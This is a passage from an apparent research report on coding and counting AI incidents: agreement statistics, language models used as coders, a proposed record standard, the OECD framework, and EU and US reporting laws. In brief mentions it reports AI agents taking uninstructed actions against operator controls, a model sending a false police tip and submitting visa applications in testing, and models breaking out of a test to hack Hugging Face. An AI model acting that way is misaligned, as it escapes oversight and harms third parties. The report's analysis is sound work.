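In a more extreme case, from *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026), human annotators and a committee of three language models judged whether an AI agent had broken a rule in 30 test runs. They agreed on 24 runs, but kappa was only 0.14, because the committee found just one of the five violations the humans had found. A committee that never reported a violation would have agreed with the humans on 25 runs.

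Researchers often use Krippendorff's alpha instead of kappa when there are more than two coders, when some coders have skipped some records, or when the labels form a scale. Alpha compares the disagreement observed (Do) with the disagreement expected by chance (De):

**α = 1 − Do / De**

On a severity scale, alpha can give more weight to a disagreement between "negligible" and "catastrophic" than to one between neighbouring levels. When two coders assign yes-or-no labels, the two measures are usually similar. Alpha for the 100 records above is also about 0.37.

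### Why the usual thresholds are arbitrary

No value of kappa or alpha marks the point at which labels become good enough. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) uses a popular scale by the statisticians Landis and Koch, on which 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial" agreement and anything higher is "almost perfect". Landis and Koch called these divisions arbitrary. Jiao and colleagues follow Krippendorff, who recommends drawing firm conclusions only above 0.80 and tentative ones from 0.67. A score of 0.70 is therefore "substantial" on Landis and Koch's scale but supports only tentative conclusions under Krippendorff's recommendation.

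Agreement scores also depend on how many categories a scheme uses. In *Beyond Feeling Better* (2026), a study of emotional-support conversations, four sets of AI-generated labels had a mean kappa of 0.63 with ten categories. When the researchers merged the same labels into three groups, the mean rose to 0.72.

The level of agreement needed depends on what the labels are for. An engineer looking for incidents to read can tolerate many wrong labels, because she will notice them when she reads the articles. A regulator comparing two companies whose totals differ by 10 per cent needs far more accurate labels.

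### Results from studies of AI incidents

In several recent studies, a language model labelled a large collection of incidents and people checked a sample. Popchanovska and colleagues had GPT-5-mini sort the responses reported in 6,893 records into 32 types, such as investigations, lawsuits and denials. Two people then labelled 300 of these records without seeing each other's answers or the model's. Mengesha and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Haiku to search AIID and compared its answers with those of three people on harm from autonomous vehicles and four people on chatbots and self-harm.

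De Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues (2026) applied GPT-5 to 1,256 AIID incidents in *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents*. The model first identified which incidents happened at work, then which tasks the AI had been doing, and finally whether the AI had caused the incident because its traits were wrong for the task. Two researchers checked each step on 100 incidents. Allmendinger and colleagues compared one person's labels with those of "Coder A", apparently a language model.

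Two other studies report agreement only between human coders. *AI Ethics Issues in Real World* (2022) sorts AIID records by ethical issue and by how AI was used, and *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) sorts AI failures by the kind of measurement error behind them.

| Study | What the coders decided | Agreement between people | Agreement between model and people |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI Ethics Issues in Real World* | Use of AI and ethical issue | α 0.94 on average, 0.43 at worst | |
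| Jiao and colleagues | Type of harm to a child (150 records) | α 0.73 | |
| | What failed (same records) | α 0.67 | |
| | Whether to flag a plausible worst case (same records) | κ 0.58 | |
| Popchanovska and colleagues | Type of response (300 records) | κ 0.76 overall, 0.17 at worst | κ 0.84 and 0.88 |
| Mengesha and colleagues | Whether a record matches a question about autonomous vehicles | mean κ 0.56 | mean κ 0.69 |
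| | Whether a record matches a question about chatbots and self-harm | mean κ 0.68 | mean κ 0.81 |
| De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues | Whether it happened at work (100 incidents) | κ 0.79 | κ 0.66, then 0.85 |
| | Which tasks AI was doing (100 incidents) | κ 0.89 | κ 0.76, then 0.97 |
| | Whether the wrong traits caused it (100 incidents) | κ 0.87 | κ 0.90 |
| Allmendinger and colleagues | Several labels, including type of risk (100 incidents) | | κ 0.92 |
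| *Evaluation Blindness* | Kind of measurement error (20 incidents) | perfect | |

In all three studies that allow the comparison, the model agreed with people more than people agreed with each other. Popchanovska and colleagues conclude that their model's labels differ from human labels no more than human labels normally differ from each other. This is good evidence that a language model can apply a coding scheme about as consistently as a person, but several of the scores are less impressive than they look.

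MIT discloses much less about its AI Incident Tracker. On its harm taxonomy page, MIT says the model's agreement with a consensus of human experts is "comparable to" the agreement between two independent experts, but gives no figure. It also says that an article is forthcoming, that spot-checks have led to improvements, and that some wrong labels probably remain.

Even if MIT's comparison is right, the model could be less accurate than the experts. Suppose a label applies to half of all records, two experts each label 90 per cent of records correctly, and discussion removes every mistake. Before the discussion, the experts would agree on only 82 per cent of records, because either might be wrong. A model that matched their final consensus on 82 per cent would look as reliable as the experts but make almost twice as many mistakes as either one. De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues also compare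 their model with a consensus, so beating their human benchmark is easier than it appears.

### Weak categories behind good averages

*AI Ethics Issues in Real World* reports an average alpha of 0.94, but the score for AI recruitment is only 0.43. When software decided to dismiss an employee, one coder filed the case under recruitment and the other under supervision. Either choice is defensible, and a one-sentence rule would have resolved the disagreement. The published results follow the first author's coding, so the number of recruitment incidents depends partly on one person's preference.

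Popchanovska and colleagues' lowest kappa, 0.17, was for "Conflict of Interest Protections". The two annotators gave the same answer for about 97 per cent of records, but only because the label was so rare. The pooled kappa of 0.76 is no reason to trust a count of that category. The annotators gave the same set of labels to only 81 of the 300 records, since a record could have up to five labels and a single difference counted as a mismatch.

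Combining two questions into one can also hide weak agreement on one of them. In Mengesha and colleagues' test, a record was a full match only if it involved the right people or systems and the right kind of harm. The model did well on this combined decision for autonomous vehicles. But on whether the harm had occurred, which a count of harms mainly depends on, its mean kappa with the human raters was 0.51, compared with 0.80 among the raters themselves.

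Disagreement matters less when the categories coders confuse belong to the same broader group. Jiao and colleagues treat all their findings about failure modes as provisional because alpha was only 0.67. Their coders had most trouble separating violations of contextual norms from breaches of governance rules, and improper use from malicious use. The first two categories both fall under organisational and deployment failures, which account for 779 of the 1,331 incidents, and the other two both fall under misuse. The ranking of individual failure modes is therefore uncertain, but the broader finding that organisational and deployment failures far outnumber the 196 technical failures of the model itself is probably more reliable.

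### Small samples and reused ones

*Evaluation Blindness* presents perfect agreement between its author and an engineer at Meta as strong evidence that its categories are unambiguous. The two labelled only 20 incidents. Coders who normally disagree on one incident in seven would have about a 5 per cent chance of agreeing on all 20.

Mengesha and colleagues are more cautious and call their own test a "sanity-check". They ran one model once, with three or four human raters per question. On chatbots, one rater's answers matched the model's perfectly, so the researchers suspected that this rater had seen the model's labels. If the average of 0.81 includes that rater, the other three average about 0.75, which is still above the human figure of 0.68.

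The workplace study has a different problem, because the researchers tested a revised prompt on the same 100 incidents they had used to revise it. When GPT-5 first identified the tasks that AI had been doing, its kappa with the researchers' consensus was 0.76. The researchers found that the model often chose plausible tasks from the wrong sector, so they changed the prompt to require a matching sector, and kappa rose to 0.97. The higher score shows that the change fixed mistakes in those incidents, but not how well the prompt works on incidents the researchers had not examined. A fresh sample of 100 would have tested that. The rise from 0.66 to 0.85 in the first step has the same weakness.

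In the second and third steps, the researchers recorded whether they agreed with the model's answers instead of labeling the incidents from scratch. A plausible answer is easy to accept, particularly when the alternative is to search a long list of tasks for a better one. This could have raised both the agreement between the two researchers and their agreement with the model.

### What better definitions can fix

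CSET, the Georgetown research centre, designed its harm taxonomy partly to make annotators' labels more consistent. The taxonomy separates tangible harm, which requires an observable injury, loss or damage, from intangible harm, which usually can't be observed directly and often depends on social norms or culture. It also distinguishes harm that occurred from near misses and possible future harm. CSET revised its definitions, examples and procedures several times, and added questions about each event's circumstances to focus annotators on the essential details.

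Paeth and colleagues report, without giving figures, that this work reduced disagreement but did not remove it, partly because annotators bring their own cultural and personal experience to the task. *HarmPot* (2024), a study of how much offline harm social media posts might cause, gives some idea of how much agreement might improve. Agreement among three annotators was 0.25 in the first round. The researchers then merged overlapping categories, added new ones and clarified the instructions, and agreement rose to 0.53 in the second round.

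Low scores can also help researchers find bad definitions. For *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (2024), a working group made over 1,000 annotations of 39 AIAAIC incidents in nine rounds, and used alpha to find contentious wording and gaps. In *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024), which proposes a taxonomy of AI security incidents, three of the authors labelled five incidents and disagreed most about harm. Two of them knew much less about harm than the third, so clearer guidelines might have helped.

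Other disagreements would remain under any definition. If an advertising system shows a well-paid job mainly to men, two coders can accept CSET's definitions and still disagree about whether any woman missed out on a job she would otherwise have got. The articles don't contain the answer, so each coder has to guess.

Coders can agree about causes under favourable conditions. For *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025), engineers sorted 156 failures of services that run AI models by root cause, using a rulebook they had refined on a pilot sample. When the researchers relabelled 31 of the incidents, kappa was 0.89, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.75 to 1.00. But these coders had only four broad technical causes to choose from, all the incidents came from one kind of service, and the engineers presumably had better information than a newspaper would. AIID's coders, by contrast,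 work from public reports on subjects as varied as surgical navigation and deepfakes.

### Agreeing on a false cause

Autopilot was not in use during the fatal Tesla crash in Spring, Texas. Two people labelling the crash a few days later from the early articles might still reasonably have blamed Autopilot. A language model given the same articles would probably have made the same mistake, and its agreement would have looked like independent confirmation.

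Coders can agree on every record in a collection even when some of their labels are false. In a hypothetical set of 100 crash records, early articles blame the software in 40, and investigators later find that it played no part in 15 of those. Coders who follow the articles carefully will agree on all 100 records, so kappa will be 1, but 15 of the 40 labels blaming the software will be false. Adding more coders would not reveal the errors unless they had better evidence.

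Reliability is necessary for a valid set of labels but can't establish that the labels are true. Poor reliability is more informative, because if two coders give a record incompatible labels, at least one of the labels must be wrong.

The difference matters most for the workplace study's main result, that AI with unsuitable traits caused 179 of 214 incidents, or about 84 per cent. The study reached this figure by having GPT-5 judge from news articles whether an incident would still have happened if the system had shown the opposite trait, such as being practical instead of imaginative. The researchers' kappa of 0.87 on this step shows that they agreed about the model's answers, but nobody observed what would have happened with a different system.

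Some of the study's causal claims are more believable than others. A lawyer's brief would probably not have cited invented cases if the chatbot had kept to real ones. It is much less clear that Amazon would have stopped wrongly dismissing delivery drivers if its software had been "explainable" instead of "fast", because Amazon might have kept the same punctuality rules and explained them clearly.

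A label can also fit the article but not the incident. One AIID record describes ChatGPT falsely stating that a Norwegian man had killed two of his sons. The labeling model gave this record a label for restricting an AI system, but the only restriction in the article was Apple's suspension of its news summary tool in Britain. Popchanovska and colleagues noticed the error when they studied the case in detail. Their agreement test could easily have missed it, because the annotators saw only the list of actions that GPT-5-mini had extracted, not the full article.

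### The case for and against language models as coders

The best argument for using language models as coders is that people can't keep up with the number of incidents. By 2024, annotators had applied CSET's harm taxonomy to only 214 of the more than 750 incidents in AIID, and the GMF taxonomy to even fewer. In Popchanovska and colleagues' study, GPT-5-mini labelled about 23 records for every one that the annotators checked.

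A model can also recode the whole archive, from 2015 to 2026, with one prompt whenever a definition changes. Human coders would have to repeat years of work or leave old records under the old rule, in which case a change in coding could be mistaken for a change in the incidents themselves. Newer models may also do better than Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024 that performed respectably in Mengesha and colleagues' test.

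But models are less consistent than this argument assumes. The four sets of labels in *Beyond Feeling Better* came from two runs of one model and one run each of two models from other companies. Kappa for the six pairs ranged from 0.55 to 0.75, so the model's agreement with itself was no higher than 0.75. The sample was only 40 turns of conversation, and coding emotional support may be harder than coding incidents. The researchers also kept a fixed copy of the labels, because companies can change a hosted model without telling its users. For the same reason, anyone who recodes an archive two years later may be using a different model under the same name.

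The more serious risk is that a model will repeat the same mistake throughout the database. Volunteers tend to misread articles in different ways, so a second volunteer has a fair chance of noticing an error. If a model labels driver assistance as on whenever an article mentions a Tesla, it will mislabel every Tesla crash in which driver assistance was off, and running the model again will reproduce the error. Using several models helps only if their mistakes differ. The committee of Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 missed four of five violations, even though the models came from three different companies. But the test was small, and the two human annotators had a kappa of only 0.52, so the models may have been right about some of the disputed runs.

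Popchanovska and colleagues also checked whether GPT-5-mini had summarized its sources correctly. They used a stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, to compare 375 extracted statements with the original articles, and it rated 87 per cent of them as faithful. Most of the others omitted a qualification or the name of whoever made the claim. Such omissions are particularly harmful in a database of allegations, because they can turn "the family alleges that the chatbot encouraged him" into "the chatbot encouraged him". Errors were concentrated in non-English articles, so automatic coding may be least accurate for the countries that the databases already cover worst.

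*Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* recommends using language models only to support human annotators. That 2024 advice now seems too strict for labels that anyone can check against the article, such as the country, the sector or the type of harm alleged, but it is still sound for causes. A better model will read an article more accurately, but it can't be used to determine from the article whether an engineer asked Kiro for a rebuild or a surgeon trusted the screen.

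Models could improve causal labels more by looking for evidence that appeared after the original coding. A model that regularly searched for court rulings and investigators' reports on old incidents could have found the NTSB's conclusions about the Spring crash and flagged AIID's outdated record for an editor to review.

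## A coding standard for AI incident records

To count records from different databases together, researchers need the same facts about each event, recorded in the same way. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, point out that AI incidents have no standard for this, and they expect transparency efforts to be unreliable until one exists. The OECD has published a candidate, *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025), which lists 29 items that a report could contain, but several of the items that matter most for counting are optional or missing.

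### Eight fields

Eight fields would deal with most of the faults in today's records.

| Field | Fault it addresses | Who proposes or uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Case definition | Totals that mix harms, near misses and warnings | Mengesha and colleagues |
| Date of the event, apart from the date of the report | Late reports that look like new harm | The FDA's device database; Perset and colleagues (event date only, optional) |
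| System and version | Different systems pooled under one product name | Perset and colleagues (optional); Ezell and colleagues |
| Causal role | Involvement counted as cause | Perset and colleagues and Kumar and colleagues, with different categories |
| Grade of evidence | Allegations counted as findings | Drug-safety assessors; Kumar and colleagues, in part |
| Number of people harmed | One record that could mean one victim or 20,000 | Mengesha and colleagues; Perset and colleagues (optional) |
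| Links to related records | Duplicates and split events | Drug-safety specialists; Kumar and colleagues, for merged reports |
| Dated history of corrections | Labels that stay after new evidence has refuted them | Kumar and colleagues, in part |

None of these schemes has all eight fields. The combination is inferred from the faults, as are the suggestions below for filling in the fields, except those with a named source.

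Mengesha and colleagues offer a template for the case definition, which they call SORT (subject, opportunity, risk event, timeframe). Its questions take the form "Among [S] that [O], how many [R] per [T]?" A researcher might ask, "Among care-home residents who fall in a room with an AI fall monitor, how many per year lie without help because the monitor misses the fall?" A record matches the question fully, partly or not at all. If partial matches greatly outnumber full ones, the question may be too narrow.

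A definition is hard to apply if it depends on the cause of the event. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes voluntary guidance that three US agencies published in October 2026. The guidance defines a "control incident" as one in which an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls. An event does not qualify if hostile instructions from outside were the primary cause. An editor who reads that an agent has leaked a customer's files therefore can't tell whether it was a control incident until someone establishes why the agent did it. A database would do better to admit records based on observable facts and put the cause in its own field.

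Dates need more care than they usually get. One of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026 during testing. According to Hoefer, Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October. A chart based on the date of notification would put the event in the wrong quarter. If records included the dates of both the event and its detection, researchers could also measure how long such events go unnoticed.

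The grade of evidence could have four values: an allegation, a news report with evidence of its own, a company's statement, and a finding by a court or an investigator. The first three don't form a ranking. Tesla's statement about the crash in Spring, Texas, was right when most early coverage was wrong, but the Nebraska lawyer's denial was false. Editors should also grade each claim separately. Amazon confirmed the December 2025 outage in a statement, but only unnamed sources say that Kiro deleted the environment.

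A record should give the number of people harmed as a range and list confirmed victims separately from estimated ones. It also has to count actions separately from people harmed. In another episode that Hoefer describes, an Anthropic model submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to a live State Department website. The department processed none of them, so a record could show one episode, 20 actions and no known victims.

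### The OECD's common reporting framework

Perset and colleagues began with 88 possible items from four sources: AIID, AIM, the OECD's portal on product recalls, and its system for classifying AI. They kept ten because at least three of the sources already used them, and added 19 that covered other important details. Only seven of the 29 items are mandatory.

| Dimension | Mandatory | Optional |
|---|---|---|
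| Incident metadata | Title; description; how the AI system relates to the incident; details of the submitter; supporting material | Date of first known occurrence; country; name and version of the system; developer or deployer |
| Harm details | Severity; type of harm | Amount of harm; unintended or wrongful use |
| People and planet | | Affected groups; effects on human rights; relevant OECD principles |
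| Economic context | | Industry; business function; critical infrastructure; breadth of deployment |
| Data and input | | Link to training data |
| AI model | | Link to the model; usage rights; interaction of several AI systems |
| Task and output | | Task; level of autonomy |
| Other | | Actions taken; steps to reproduce the incident; further information |

Some optional items would be very useful. Steps to reproduce the incident would let an investigator rerun a failure. Breadth of deployment, which ranges from a pilot project to use across several sectors or countries, gives a rough idea of exposure. The submitter must also state their relationship to the incident, such as user, victim or employee of the developer, which helps readers spot conflicts of interest.

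The framework is weaker on cause. Submitters can tick any of six links between the system and the incident that apply: direct cause, contributing factor, failure to act when it should have, overreliance or intentional misuse, human error, and breaking the law. If a dosing tool suggests ten times the right dose and a nurse accepts it, one submitter could reasonably tick direct cause, contributing factor, overreliance and human error, while another might tick only direct cause. Adding up the ticks would give more causes than incidents, and the totals would depend on each submitter's habits.

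Overreliance and deliberate misuse also share one category, although a doctor who trusts a wrong diagnosis has little in common with someone who uses face recognition to spy on people. No category covers a system that was present but made no difference. Above all, the submitter chooses the link, and no field records how strong the evidence for it is.

The framework gives almost no guidance on counting incidents. It uses the OECD's definition of an incident, which covers both a single event and a "series of events", but gives no rule for distinguishing the two. It has no field for related records or corrections, so if a victim and a company both report the same event, an editor would have to match the reports by their text, possibly without a date. The form also allows more than one severity level, so a submitter could label the same event both a hazard and an incident.

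Perset and colleagues designed their format as a minimum and expect some users to make more items mandatory. A database could require three of the optional items (event date, system and version, and amount of harm) and add fields for the case definition, evidence, links and corrections. It would then have all eight fields and remain compatible with the OECD's format, though it would still need clearer categories for causal role.

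### Debatable cases in the Agent Incident Registry

The Agent Incident Registry has stricter evidence requirements and records uncertainty more openly. Kumar and colleagues admit a record only if they can retrieve a source and quote the passage that establishes the event or vulnerability. They rate 457 of their 487 records as high-confidence. The other 30 rely on secondary reports because the original source was unavailable. They exclude another 52 leads from the registry and its statistics because these have no retrievable source. They mark a field as unknown when the sources don't contain the information.

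Each record has exactly one causal role. The agent acted in 380 records, an AI system was the target in 69, a person acted on an AI system's output in 36, and someone only elicited a response in the remaining two. Some cases are hard to classify. For example, when an assistant automatically fetches a web address hidden in an email, the registry counts this as the agent acting if no person chose to make the request. A separate flag marks the 113 records whose role is debatable.

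The flag lets readers test how much a result depends on these judgements. Of the 380 records in which the agent acted, 124 involved actual harm.

| Treatment of the debatable records | Records with harm | Records in which the agent acted | Share with harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the curators' labels | 124 | 380 | 33% |
| Leave them out | 100 | 315 | 32% |
| Relabel them to make the share as low as possible | 100 | about 372 | 27% |
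| Relabel them to make the share as high as possible | about 156 | about 371 | 42% |

Kumar and colleagues publish the percentages. The approximate counts in the last two rows are inferred, and they fit the percentages if about 56 of the 113 debatable records involved harm. The lowest share comes from assuming that the agent acted in all the debatable cases without harm and in none of those with harm. The highest comes from assuming the opposite.

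The debatable records matter more than leaving them out suggests, since the two extremes are 15 percentage points apart. The truth is probably close to a third, because each extreme requires every doubtful judgement to be wrong in the same direction. Even so, the full range should accompany the headline figure. The check also covers only the records that curators flagged as doubtful, so it misses any that a curator got wrong with confidence.

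AIID could copy this with little effort. A flag on the Kiro record, for example, would let researchers calculate their totals with and without that record.

### Checking that coders agree

A second person reviewed every record in the Agent Incident Registry but could see the existing labels, so Kumar and colleagues report no agreement statistic. A fuller protocol would have six steps.

| Step | What coders do | Where it comes from |
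|---|---|---|
| Written codebook | Follow a definition for every label and a rule for borderline cases, with "unknown" always allowed | CSET's harm taxonomy and Kumar and colleagues |
| Blind double coding | Label a random sample without seeing each other's answers or a model's | Popchanovska and colleagues |
| Results for each field | Publish the agreement and the frequency of every label, not only an average | Some studies report parts of this; making it a requirement is inferred |
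| Adjudication | Have a third person settle disagreements, and keep the original labels | Kumar and colleagues use a curator to settle classifications; the third person and keeping the originals are inferred |
| Held-out reference set | Test on records that nobody used to write the codebook or the model's prompt | Inferred from the workplace study, which reused its test incidents |
| Repeat checks | Label the reference set again whenever the coders, the model or the codebook changes | Inferred from the way companies alter hosted models |

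A simple random sample works badly for rare labels. Suppose a database has 2,000 records, and a model labels 100 of them as malfunctions. A random sample of 200 would include only about ten of these, too few for a stable estimate of kappa. Coders could instead check all 100, plus a random 200 of the other 1,900.

If the coders confirm 80 of the model's 100 positive labels and find 4 missed malfunctions among the 200, the model missed an estimated 1,900 × 4/200 = 38 in total. The database would then contain about 118 malfunctions. The number missed could plausibly be from 15 to 95, so the total could be between 95 and 175. Checking only the positive labels would have suggested a total of 80. When calculating kappa, the coders would also have to weight the two groups by their real sizes.

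The reference set should include some incidents that investigators have since explained, such as the Spring crash. Coders would see only the articles from the first week, and an organiser would compare their causal labels with the official findings. This would measure how often early coverage leads careful coders to the wrong cause. The result would apply best to events like fatal crashes, because official bodies rarely investigate a chatbot's bad advice or a refused loan.

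### One story coded twice

An invented example shows how the fields are used together. On 4 March, a local newspaper reports that an AI fall monitor in a care home missed two residents who fell the night before and lay on the floor until morning. The only source for the monitor's failure is one resident's daughter.

In September, the care regulator publishes its findings. The falls happened on the night of 1 March. The monitor wrongly classified one resident, who was lying still, as asleep, and the home had cancelled the hourly checks that would have found her. The other resident fell in a bathroom that had no monitor. The maker's logs also show that the same version missed a fall in January at another home, where a resident was injured.

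| Field | Day one | After the investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Case definition (the fall-monitor question above) | Two suspected cases | One confirmed case, one rejected |
| Event date | 3 March | 1 March |
| First report | 4 March | 4 March |
| System and version | Fall monitor, version unknown | Fall monitor, version 4.2 |
| Causal role | Malfunction | Contribution |
| Evidence for the role | Allegation | Regulator's finding |
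| People harmed | 2 | 1 |
| Related records | None | The January fall, now a separate record |
| Corrections | None | 10 September: date, version, role, evidence, number and links changed, citing the regulator |

Only the date of the first report stays the same. Yet the year's total for this kind of harm remains two, because the January case replaces the bathroom fall in the count. Someone who looked only at the total would conclude that the first report was right.

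If the September version used only the OECD's seven mandatory items, it could show that the monitor was a contributing factor, but the date, version and number of victims might appear only in the description. The framework also doesn't explain how to revise an earlier report, so the regulator's findings could be submitted as a second report and create a duplicate.

### What legal reporting duties will add

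New laws will require some companies to report AI incidents, but they will probably add little to public databases for several years.

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. The deadlines range from two to 15 days, depending on the severity and type of incident, according to the law firm Jones Walker. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) says the rules apply from August 2026, but the EU has since changed the timetable.

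Under the amended text, reproduced in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, most of the Act has applied since 2 August 2026. Article 73 has no separate date, so it is formally in force. But the rules that determine which systems are high-risk start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, education and law enforcement, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. Article 73 will therefore probably apply to very little until those dates, though the Act doesn't say so explicitly. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities. The final guidance on Article 73 was also still missing in summer 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

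The same regulation exempts most high-risk systems on the market before those dates unless their design changes significantly, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Early legal reports will therefore come disproportionately from new and redesigned systems. An analyst comparing these systems with older ones could easily mistake this legal difference for a difference in safety.

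Reports will also go to different offices. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the European Commission's AI Office will receive reports about systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and about AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. A separate reporting duty, under Article 55, covers general-purpose models that pose systemic risk. The Commission published a template for those reports in November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of digital regulation. Mengesha and colleagues note that nobody is required to combine the reports or make them public. Without a shared identifier, an event that falls under two duties could be counted twice even in official figures.

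The American state laws are narrower. According to Mengesha and colleagues, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover a handful of frontier developers and only catastrophic-scale harm, security breaches and loss of control, and neither requires the reports to be published. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) puts New York's threshold at $500 million in annual revenue. From January 2027, developers that meet it will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California.

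Even a dramatic event can fall outside these categories. When OpenAI's models broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, Californian officials said the incident did not meet the state's threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. OpenAI did notify the EU. Herbosch (2026, *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*) considers the incident reportable under the EU AI Act but warns that future ones may not be. By late November, the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

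The amended Act requires the AI Office to publish its decisions against companies that break the rules, including the companies' names and any penalties. The Office can also order a company to keep data and documents, which could preserve logs that would otherwise expire. But the published decisions will cover a small and unusual selection of incidents, those in which the Office found a breach of the law, so databases will still depend on journalists for most of the rest.

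### Objections to a common standard

The most obvious objection is the extra work. If filling in the eight fields took an editor 15 extra minutes per record, which is a guess, the 148 incidents that AIID added between May and July 2026 would have needed 37 more hours, a lot for a small team but not impossible. AIM's 19,672 records would need about 4,900 hours, or nearly three years of one person's work. Software could fill in AIM's dates, system names and links, and people could grade the causal evidence in a random sample of 500 records in about 125 hours.

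Some of that effort would be wasted, because public sources often don't contain the answer. In the Agent Incident Registry, the sources for 390 of 487 records don't show how the system's safeguards performed, and the field for the agent's access to tools is "unknown" in every record. This is a good reason to keep the list short and drop fields that nobody can fill.

Fixed categories can also oversimplify a complicated incident. The care-home label "contribution" leaves out the cancelled checks, which may be the most important fact for another home. Keeping the description and the quoted evidence next to the label preserves such details. Kumar and colleagues sort the ways incidents began into eight broad families and keep the original wording. Drug-safety coders can likewise use MedDRA to count reactions at several levels of detail.

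A longer form might discourage people from submitting anything. Volunteers need not see most of it, because an editor can start work with a link and a sentence about what happened. In *AI Incidents*, Dixon and Frase (2025) propose standard contents for mandatory reports that would also inform voluntary and citizen reports. A victim's short account could then share its basic fields with the company's detailed one, making the two easier to match.

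Companies have stronger reasons to stay silent. Hoefer points out that a candid report could help a plaintiff or prosecutor establish what a company knew and when. Matias and Zhang think the RAISE Act gives some organisations an incentive to avoid reporting, and they recommend making reports easier to file, with strong standards on conflicts of interest. GovAI suggests piloting legal protection for companies that report early and honestly. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which examines nine cases of incident reporting in safety-critical industries, treats enforcement and the reporter's anonymity as separate choices, so a law could require reports without revealing who sent them. None of these proposals fully answers the objection, because greater confidentiality may encourage companies to report more but will reduce what the public learns from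 their reports.

The best objection to a standard is that it is too early for one. The American guidance on control incidents appeared only in October 2026, so a list of failure types from 2024 would probably have had no category for them. Perset and colleagues argue the opposite, that aligning national systems after countries have built them would be costly and inefficient. Each argument is right about some of the fields in a record. Event dates, version numbers, evidence grades and links between records will mean the same thing whatever AI systems can do in 2030, so databases could standardise them now. Types of failure will keep changing, so each record should state which edition of the codebook the coder used. Someone can then find the old labels and recode them from the quoted evidence.

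## From counts to estimates of risk

Better coding would make incident records easier to count, but the totals would still miss most harms and would not account for how much people use AI. Both gaps undermine the common argument that a rise in recorded incidents means AI is becoming more dangerous.

### The argument from rising counts

Recorded incidents are rising. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it*, which uses Stanford University's figures, gives AIID's total as 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, an increase of 55 per cent. The OECD's monthly count reached 435 at the start of 2026. On 10 November 2026, the front page of the OECD's *AIM* listed about 18,935 incidents and hazards. By 6 December, the total was about 19,672. The monitor was therefore adding roughly 28 records a day, up from about 22 a day between the end of April and 10 November.

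The conclusion needs two more premises. More records must mean more harmful events, and more harmful events must mean more harm each time someone uses AI. Leaving aside records without AI harm, the growth in a count between two years is

**N₂/N₁ = (E₂/E₁) × (h₂/h₁) × (p₂/p₁) × (d₂/d₁)**

For AIID the left side is 1.55, so the rate of harm, h, rose only if exposure, inclusion probability and records per event together grew by less than 55 per cent.

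AI use may well have grown by more than the number of recorded incidents. ChatGPT had about 300 million weekly users in January 2025 and about 850 million that December. ChatGPT doesn't represent all AI use, but growth on that scale could explain the whole increase in records even if harm per use stayed the same. Press coverage has also grown, and Atherton told Booth (2026), in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, that the rise in incidents partly reflects closer media scrutiny.

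AIM's newest records show how a single piece of news can add several records to a count. Four records dated 4 and 5 December 2026 stem at least partly from fears that AI could weaken encryption. They cover unreleased models' discovery of weaknesses, a security assessment of the companies that built the models, Binance's fund and a fall in the price of Bitcoin. Two more records, a day apart, describe warnings from the head of Britain's intelligence service MI6 and spell that person's name differently.

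The total number of reports can also rise while some categories fall. According to Booth, reports of AI-generated misinformation and of discrimination fell in 2025, while reports of malicious use have grown eightfold since 2022. An increase driven by scams is weak evidence about whether hiring software has become less fair.

Some people who call AI "more dangerous" mean only that it does more harm in total. They may be right even if harm per use has fallen, since a safer product with many more users can still hurt more people. But they still have to show that the additional records reflect additional harm.

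### Why news volume is a poor substitute for use

One possible correction is the OECD's comparison, mentioned earlier, of incidents with all AI news. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) also uses shares. It sorts media reports into 14 themes, such as child safety and cyberattacks, and finds that some make up a growing share of coverage, some a shrinking share, and some come and go.

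AIM starts from about 1,000 AI-related news events a day, so 28 records a day is about 2.8 per cent of them. If elections and data-centre investment doubled the number of AI news events next year while AIM's records rose to 42 a day, the share would fall to 2.1 per cent even though the number of records had risen by half, and neither percentage takes into account how many people used AI.

The volume of AI news and the amount of AI use can easily diverge. A fall in a chipmaker's share price adds to AI news without anyone using AI more, and routine uses, such as drafting emails with a chatbot, don't get news coverage.

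The share works better as a rough correction for attention. If newspapers doubled all their AI coverage, including incidents, the count would double and the share would stay the same. This holds only if editors keep giving incidents the same priority relative to other AI stories. Incidents under a theme may be harming more people than before even if the theme's share of coverage is shrinking.

### Estimating harm and exposure separately

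Mengesha and colleagues propose a method that doesn't require a complete count. An analyst writes a monitoring question using the researchers' SORT template, then estimates the amounts of harm and exposure separately for two periods and compares how fast each has grown.

Each estimate gets a grade according to its source.

| Tier | Source of the estimate | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Direct measurement | One authoritative source, such as compulsory crash reports, has the figure |
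| 2 | Several partial sources combined | No single source is complete, but together they support an estimate |
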